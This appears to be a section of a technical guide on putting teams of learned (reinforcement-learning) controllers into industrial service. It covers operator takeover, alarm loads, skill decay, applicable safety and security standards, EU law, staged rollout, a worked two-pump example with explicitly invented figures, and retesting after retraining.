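The learned teams picked 11 to 19% more than the better rule, but the pickers were simulated, and their policies were trained together with the vehicles'. The figures come from the last 50 training episodes, so the vehicles were never tested with an unfamiliar picker. Each simulated picker goes to the location its policy selects, and every agent receives the others' current and target locations. A real picker might take a different aisle, stop to help a colleague or walk ahead to wait for a vehicle, which the simulated pickers couldn't do.

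The results therefore support using learning to assign work, but they do not show that the team is robust to people. No published experiment seems to have tested such a team with real pickers or assembly workers. A useful first step would be to rerun the simulation with pickers who ignore one instruction in ten or work at half speed, and compare the drop in performance with that under the two rules. Krnjaic and colleagues leave travel distance and employee welfare for future work, so a higher pick rate might mean that pickers walk more.

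### Taking over from several agents

*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes Bainbridge's remark that automation leaves people in a control room with two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. Taking over from a team of agents is harder than taking over from one controller, because an agent whose readings look wrong may only be reacting to another. If pump 1 speeds up for no good reason, the pressure rises and pump 2 slows down in response, so both look unusual.

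The operator needs to know which agent first departed from normal, what the fallback controller will do, and how much time is left. Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to notice an alarm, 60 seconds to check each suspect agent and 20 seconds to act. With four suspects, the response can take 20 + 4 × 60 + 20 = 280 seconds. If the display correctly identifies the agent, it takes 100 seconds. If the level in the earlier tank example rose by only 0.2 cm a second, the operator would have 150 seconds and could prevent an overflow only if the display identified the agent. At the original 2 cm a second, the operator would have 15 seconds, which is too little time even with the agent identified.

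The operator also needs to know what the fallback will do next, because together they could overcorrect. If the operator slows pump 1 while the fallback slows pump 2, the flow may drop too far.

An operator who runs pump 1 by hand becomes a teammate of the agent that still runs pump 2. If the operator slows pump 1 to reduce the flow, pump 2's agent may speed up to restore it. The engineer should therefore test manual takeovers of every agent and give the operator one command that moves the whole team to its fallback. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) includes a test that could serve as a model, in which the partner's policy changes halfway through a run.

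A takeover also needs a clear end. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a driver who takes control until the car has passed a construction site. Similarly, the operator might run pump 1 until a technician has replaced its gauge.

### How many alarms are too many?

According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the ISA 18.2 standard suggests one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten minutes. Experiments at Louisiana State University suggest that people can briefly handle more. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that students performed equally well with one to ten alarms in ten minutes, but alarms began to queue at 20. In hour-long tests, serious queues formed only at 30 per ten minutes. *Performance of control room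 operators in alarm management* (2011) describes a similar test with pipeline operators.

The 90 detectors in the earlier example would produce about 5.4 false alarms every ten minutes. The students could have kept up with that number, but it is well above the standard's steady rate, and operators who know that almost every alarm is false may stop checking them. A real fault could also set off all nine detectors watching one agent at the same time. The display should combine these alarms into one message, such as "Pump 1 is acting unusually, according to nine of nine detectors."

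Serious upsets can trigger far more alarms. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes simulated alarm floods that averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, or one every 5.5 seconds. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton argues that reducing the number of alarms has often disappointed because it deprives operators of information. In his experiment, detection was affected by how fast alarms appeared but not by the share that were relevant, which was between 2 and 10%. This favours grouping alarms over deleting them. Adding a stage between "normal" and "alarm" may also help, since participants in an experiment by Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones.

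Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested both alarm filtering and AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 real participants, mostly chemical engineering students, formed four groups:

- One group had the ordinary alarms.
- One had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms.
- One had the filter and on-screen procedures.
- One had all of this and an AI system that detected faults early and suggested what to do.

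In two fairly simple upsets, the group with AI advice recovered faster and performed better overall than the group that had all the other support but no AI advice. The third upset was the one where an operator would most need advice. Participants had to keep a reactor from overheating during an alarm flood until a field operator could fix the cooling. The AI group acknowledged more alarms but didn't do significantly better. Filtering alarms did help in the flood, as fewer participants with filtered alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034).

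In a study of 47 participants, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report lower perceived workload and better situational awareness with such advice (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*). The study uses the same simulated plant and comes from the same project, so it may not be independent evidence.

### Loss of practice and late intervention

The Yokkaichi controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. This is a good sign for the controller, but operators got no practice adjusting its two valves during that time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on how operators who mostly monitor may become complacent and less alert, and then struggle to understand a failure or take back control.

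In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly people took over from automation in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, participants with less automation resolved it faster than those with more.

Skill also fades without use, though figures for control rooms are hard to find. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, novices retained about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. The estimate for errors is very uncertain (25 to 92%), and stitching under a microscope is very different from running a plant. Regular manual operation or simulator drills would still be prudent, because an operator who could run the column last year may no longer be able to.

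Intervening promptly may not help either. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants could redirect a robot that was exploring an area. Experienced operators generally improved the robot's performance, but novices did not improve it significantly, and some made it worse. In one of four scenarios, the robot did better without human intervention.

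### Does a human in the loop make a sensitive controller acceptable?

Suppliers and plant owners may argue that a controller's sensitivity to false readings doesn't matter because a person can always step in. This argument is most convincing when the process is slow, the fault is visible and the person approves each action before it takes effect. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes, so they had time to review the controller's recommendations during its six-month trial. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for an electricity grid, in which the GridOptions tool offers control-room operators several plans to relieve congestion and the operators keep full control.

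The same arrangement wouldn't work for the two pumps. Each controller acts once a second, so an operator would have to approve 7,200 actions an hour. A whole test of the KTH microgrid lasted 1.2 seconds, less time than a person would need to read an alarm. In such fast loops, the automatic limits and the fallback controller have to protect the system, and a person can only decide what to do afterwards.

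More time doesn't help if the operator receives the same false data as the controller. If an intruder makes a gauge report 4 bar when the pressure is 6, and the control-room screen uses that gauge, the operator will see nothing wrong and may approve the controller's mistake. Stuxnet exploited this weakness when it replayed recordings of normal readings. The control-room experiments described above tested alarm rates, displays and advice, but didn't measure how often operators detect a falsified screen.

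A second model may not protect operators from false sensor readings. In Abbas and colleagues' system, reinforcement learning suggests an exact control value, but the operator sees it only if it falls within a range from a separate model based on expert knowledge. This can catch a strange suggestion from the neural network, but both models use the plant's process readings, so a false reading could mislead both. The operator needs an independent way to check the readings, such as a separately wired gauge, a laboratory sample or a colleague who can read the dial at the pump.

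| Situation | What a person can realistically do |
|---|---|
| Slow process, visible fault | Reject a bad action or take over in time |
| Tank with 150 seconds left | Take over if the display names the faulty agent |
| Tank with 15 seconds left | Too late; the fallback must act |
| Microgrid that changes within milliseconds | Investigate and restart afterwards |
| Slow process, same false data on the screen | Notice the fault only with independent information |

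An engineer who counts on the operator as a layer of protection should also test the operator's response. In simulator drills, operators could face a faulty agent without warning, late in a quiet shift, sometimes with a false reading on the screen. Even if 20 operators did one drill each and all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

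## Deciding whether to put the controllers into service

Test results and operator drills provide evidence, but the plant's owner still has to decide whether the controllers may run the plant. As of late 2026, none of the main laws and standards sets a pass mark for a team of learned controllers. Their requirements cover control systems or AI systems in general, so the engineer has to work out how they apply to a team.

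### The joint guidance on AI in control systems

The most directly relevant guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners in six countries. This voluntary guidance recommends that owners first check whether an established method already meets their need. If they choose AI, it recommends testing it on a test rig, then on realistic equipment with hardware in the loop, and only then on the plant.

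CISA also recommends that owners set thresholds for returning the plant to non-AI control and limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Because nobody can approve an action every second, the guidance suggests using a safety threshold, another sensor or a change of state to determine when a person gets involved.

The guidance contains no advice on teams of learned controllers. Its most relevant passage is a warning that tighter coupling of actions can raise the risk of cascading failure. An owner could follow every recommendation by testing each pump controller separately and still miss failures caused by interactions between the controllers.

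### Security and functional-safety standards

IEC 62443 is the main series of security standards for industrial control. It divides a plant into zones, controls the connections between them, and grades protection from level 1, against accidental misuse, to level 4, against attackers with extensive resources. For a learned controller, applying the standards means restricting who can change its weights, training data and readings. Part 3-3 also requires a control system to validate its inputs and to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation.

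A false pressure reading in the correct format and range could pass such a check. The series has no test for how such a reading affects a learned policy or spreads through a team of agents. Its zones do help to justify the disturbance budget, because a budget of one affected agent is believable only if an intruder who reaches one controller can't easily reach the next.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. *Functional safety* (IEC, 2026), the current set of IEC 61511 documents, still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with a 2017 amendment. Learned pump controllers would normally belong to the ordinary control system, outside the safety instrumented system. However, under IEC 61511, an analyst may not assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years,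 however well it performed in simulation.

Suppose the safety system fails to act one time in 100. With one demand in 11 years, the expected rate of unprotected events is

$$\frac{1}{11} \times \frac{1}{100} \approx 0.0009 \text{ per year},$$

or about one in 1,100 years. If the learned team pushes the pressure to the trip limit twice a year, the rate rises to one in 50 years. More than one demand a year also puts the safety function in a different category, for which the standard sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour. Neither standard contains a method for estimating how often several learned controllers might cause a demand together.

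### How the safety standards are starting to classify AI

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which gives an example classification of technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

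The classification also considers how a plant uses the technology:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety function | No |
| B | Used only to develop a safety function | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Kept apart, so that it has no effect on the safety function | Possible |

The report's example of Level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Learned controllers that can push the pressure to its trip limit fit that description, even if the safety system has its own sensors and valve. They would then have to stop learning before they enter service. If they were also in Class III, the report would provide no accepted way to show that they reduce risk enough. The classification has no category for several controllers that react to each other, so ten agents could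 each be rated without anyone assessing how they behave together.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, adopts these classes. It covers Class I algorithms, and Class II algorithms when combined with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It also requires the hazard analysis to consider malicious actions, but refers to IEC 62443 for security requirements. IEC's 2026 entry for the new edition lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until the new one is published.

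The new specification is also unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as setting requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and one with several interacting controllers would be particularly useful.

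### European Union law after July 2026

Three EU laws may apply to the same controllers. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk, the Machinery Regulation covers machines, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements. In July 2026, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The dates below combine the amended AI Act with the dates set in the other two laws:

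| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: makers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation: general requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for listed uses, including some in critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: main security requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products |
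| By 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation: new requirements for high-risk AI |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses covered from December 2027. This category covers only safety components, and the AI Act's recital 55 describes these as protecting people or equipment without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. The category may therefore include a learned pressure monitor in a waterworks but not an ordinary pump controller.

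Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that functions in regulated products won't automatically count as high-risk if they only assist users or optimize performance and their failure poses no danger to health or safety. Two controllers that save electricity could avoid automatic high-risk classification, unless the hazard analysis shows that together they can burst a pipe.

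Where the high-risk duties apply, Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to a robustness requirement. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from its interaction with other systems. The article also covers poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. However, it does not specify an error size, a number of affected agents or a test method.

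For machinery, the Omnibus moves most of these duties into the Machinery Regulation. The amendments, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, oblige the Commission to add requirements based on the AI Act's high-risk rules, including those on quality management, record-keeping and incident reports. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A maker of warehouse vehicles with learned controllers therefore can't yet know whether it will have to test the vehicles as a fleet.

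The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design products securely, fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates. The European Union confirms in the recitals to the Omnibus that meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them. Since the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products on the market, a plant that builds a controller for its own use should ask a lawyer whether it counts as a manufacturer. The Cyber Resilience Act does not specifically address learned controllers that mislead each other.

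### Five stages of introduction

An owner can limit the consequences of an unforeseen failure by giving the agents control gradually. The figures in this plan are suggestions for the two pumps:

| Stage | What the agents do | Evidence needed to move on | Sign that means going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Control a simulated plant | They meet every pass mark, including with the real control computer | A test reveals a fault that training didn't cover |
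| Beside the plant | Read live data and log their proposed actions | The simulator predicts live readings to within the gauges' accuracy | Readings leave the range seen in training |
| Advice | Propose actions to operators | Operators accept sound proposals and reject deliberately bad ones | Operators reject a proposal as unsafe |
| Narrow closed loop | Adjust a conventional controller by a few percentage points | 3,000 hours without a trip or emergency takeover, and successful fallback drills | The agents contribute to a trip, or stay at their limits for long periods |
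| Wider closed loop | Make larger adjustments | Further tests before each new limit | Any earlier warning sign returns |

Good results at the stage beside the plant are weak evidence that the agents will work well together. The agents' outputs don't reach the pumps, so the conventional controllers determine every reading. If agent 1 proposes a speed of 64% and the PID loop holds 60%, the next pressure reading reflects 60%. The engineer can judge each proposal but can't see where a series of them would lead, or how the agents would react to each other.

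Having the agents advise operators is practical only if the operators have time to consider the advice, as they did at Yokkaichi. For the pumps, the agents could propose new set points every 15 minutes, but this wouldn't test their second-to-second decisions, so the engineer would still need short closed-loop trials with an operator ready to switch to the fallback.

Engineers can also connect one agent at a time, much as Yokogawa introduced its agents section by section at Fadhili. This limits any initial damage, but agents that work well alone may not work well together.

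The 3,000 hours follow from the same reasoning as the number of clean test runs. If emergency takeovers occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate still possible at 95% confidence is

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

After 3,000 hours, the upper bound is one takeover per 1,000 hours. By the same formula, the 840-hour run at Yokkaichi gives an upper bound of one every 280 hours, or about 12 days. Showing that the rate is no higher than $10^{-5}$ per hour would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years. Time in service therefore can't replace independent protection, and it is even weaker evidence if the season or the product hasn't changed during the trial.

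EU law also affects testing on a working plant. The Omnibus recitals extend the scope for real-world tests of high-risk AI in regulated products before the products go on sale. Member states can allow such tests under their own detailed rules for product groups that now include machinery. A supplier that wants to test vehicles with learned controllers in a customer's warehouse may therefore face different conditions in different countries.

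### Should learned teams control a plant directly?

One position is that the controllers should stay out of closed-loop control until someone can prove a limit on the damage that any disturbance in the budget can cause. Published tests give good reasons for this, since search methods can miss the worst disturbance and several defences that once looked strong have failed later tests. A PID loop is also a demanding standard to meet, because an engineer can work out in advance how it will respond to a gauge error.

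None of the official documents described above takes this position for all ordinary control. The international report reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards comes closest, since it finds no adequate methods for Class III technology at Levels A to C and notes that some safety standards forbid AI altogether. Existing certificates cover only some kinds of disturbance, so a plant that waits could go without a useful controller for years because nobody can certify it against a disturbance that the plant's interlocks would stop anyway.

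Others would allow learned control within limits that the agents can't change. Yokogawa and its customers have done this at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. CISA's advice on thresholds and failsafe mechanisms is similar, although its advice on human involvement is stricter. A hard limit on pump speed works whatever the network computes, even if its weights change. But limits fail if they depend on the same false reading as the agents, and they don't prevent harm that occurs within them, such as a spoiled batch.

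Plant owners can also treat the problem mainly as ordinary plant security. In known attacks, intruders have opened valves and breakers directly, without tuning small errors to mislead a neural network. Keeping intruders out protects both conventional and learned controllers. CISA partly supports this approach. It tells owners to integrate AI as they would any new control equipment, but it also warns of attacks specific to AI. The approach is weakest on natural faults, such as a shared calibration error.

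The disagreement comes down to facts that an engineer can partly check for a particular plant:

- **Sensitivity:** If the learned team reacts to gauge errors no more strongly than PID loops do, ordinary security and maintenance may be enough.
- **Coverage of the limits:** If independent limits stop every serious harm in the hazard analysis, a proof about the neural networks adds little.
- **Natural causes:** If common faults can produce the harmful pattern, keeping intruders out won't solve the problem.
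- **A safe state:** If a shutdown is itself dangerous, the plant can't rely on one to correct the agents' mistakes.

Limited control is the best-supported option for a process that can stop safely and has independent sensors. The case for waiting is much stronger if stopping is dangerous or if harm can occur even when the process stays within every limit.

### A worked assessment of the two pumps

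Suppose both pumps normally run at 60% speed, the pipe is at 5 bar, and an independent pressure switch stops the pumps at 6 bar. Each extra percentage point of speed, on either pump, adds 0.02 bar. The engineer has finished the test plan and run the same disturbances on two PID loops. These results are invented:

| Test | Peak pressure, learned team | Peak pressure, PID loops |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance, 300 runs | 5.1 bar | 5.1 bar |
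| Both gauges read 0.05 bar too low | 5.2 bar | 5.05 bar |
| One gauge drops to zero | 5.6 bar | 5.4 bar |
| Worst false readings found, up to 0.2 bar on both gauges | 6.1 bar without the switch | 5.2 bar |

In the last test, each agent raised its pump by 28 percentage points. At 0.02 bar per point, the two increases together added 1.12 bar. Either increase alone would have left the pressure below 5.6 bar. The PID loops shifted the pressure by only 0.2 bar, so the learned controllers are more sensitive, and the engineer should not give them full control.

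The 300 clean runs don't help much either. To show that ordinary operation causes no more than one trip in ten years, the engineer would need about 30 simulated years without a trip. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time would need 110 days on one computer to do this. The result would still depend on the simulator's accuracy.

The engineer therefore keeps the PID loops running and lets each agent adjust its pump's speed by at most $b$ percentage points:

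$$u_i = u_i^{\text{PID}} + \operatorname{clip}\big(u_i^{\text{agent}} - u_i^{\text{PID}},\, -b,\, b\big)$$

The clip function keeps the difference between the agent's output and the PID loop's within the range from $-b$ to $b$. If the PID loop's output is 60% and the agent's is 88%, a limit of 3 points gives 63%. Two agents can add at most 2 × $b$ × 0.02 = 0.04$b$ bar to what the PID loops would produce.

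The failed gauge now determines the limit, because it already takes the pressure to 5.4 bar under the PID loops alone. To stay 0.2 bar below the switch, the agents can add at most 0.4 bar, which allows a limit of 10 points. With that limit, the false readings would take the pressure to no more than 5.2 + 0.4 = 5.6 bar. This calculation assumes that the agents and PID loops don't drive each other into larger swings, so the engineer has to check it with hardware in the loop.

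With a narrow limit, the controller may cost more than it saves. Suppose the pumps use €200,000 of electricity a year. In the simulator, the agents save 2% (€4,000) with a limit of 3 points and 5% (€10,000) with a limit of 10. If the plant retrains them twice a year and each round of retraining and testing costs €3,000, it would lose €2,000 a year with the narrower limit and gain €4,000 with the wider one.

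The owner could reasonably approve a trial at 3 points, with a move to 10 points after 3,000 clean hours and another round of tests. If the agents can't reach the wider limit, the owner should remove them, because a permanent trial would lose money and give operators one more system to watch. The owner should also compare the €4,000 gain with the possible savings from model predictive control, which might be easier to maintain.

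### Retraining and software updates

Six months later, the plant replaces pump 2 with a larger one that adds 0.03 bar per percentage point, and the engineers retrain both agents. Retraining invalidates the earlier tests of the learned team, even if the training settings are the same, because another training run can produce different behaviour. It doesn't affect the calculation of the pressure limit, which doesn't depend on the agents' weights.

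The new pump voids it. With a limit of 10 points, the agents can add 10 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.5 bar. If a new test again shows 5.4 bar for the PID loops with a failed gauge, the pressure could reach 5.9 bar, which is too close to the switch. The engineer has to lower the limit to 8 points, which brings the agents' contribution back to 0.4 bar.

Other changes require different tests:

| Change | What the engineer has to repeat |
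|---|---|
| New weights for one agent | All tests of the whole team, then a period beside the plant |
| New pump, valve or pipework | The limit calculation, the check of the simulator against the plant, and all team tests |
| New gauge, range or scaling | The conversion of ε and all tests with false readings |
| Operating-system or network update | Timing tests with hardware in the loop, and the switch to the fallback |
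| New PID settings | Tests of the fallback, of limited control and of manual takeovers |
| Higher alarm threshold | Tests with false readings up to the new threshold |

Retraining one agent requires retesting the whole team, because the other agents learned to work with the old version. A supplier that updates pump 1's controller and tests only that controller hasn't tested how it works with the others.

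CISA recommends that owners continuously refine models with new plant data, but the report reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that continuous improvement moves a model away from the behaviour that engineers verified. Owners can follow both recommendations by collecting data continuously, training new versions offline and treating each version as a new controller.

An update can also change the owner's legal position. According to Cooley, AI systems on the market before the new duties start can keep their exemption only while their design stays materially unchanged. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes this grace period. Neither account settles whether retraining with the same network and reward is a significant design change, so before the first update, the supplier and owner should agree on who decides.

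Some security updates must be installed before a full round of tests can be finished. If someone finds a serious vulnerability in the control computer, the operators can switch both pumps to PID control, install the update and leave the agents disconnected until the timing and fallback tests are complete. The engineers should keep the last approved weights and software together, with a digital fingerprint of each file, so that they can restore exactly the version they tested.
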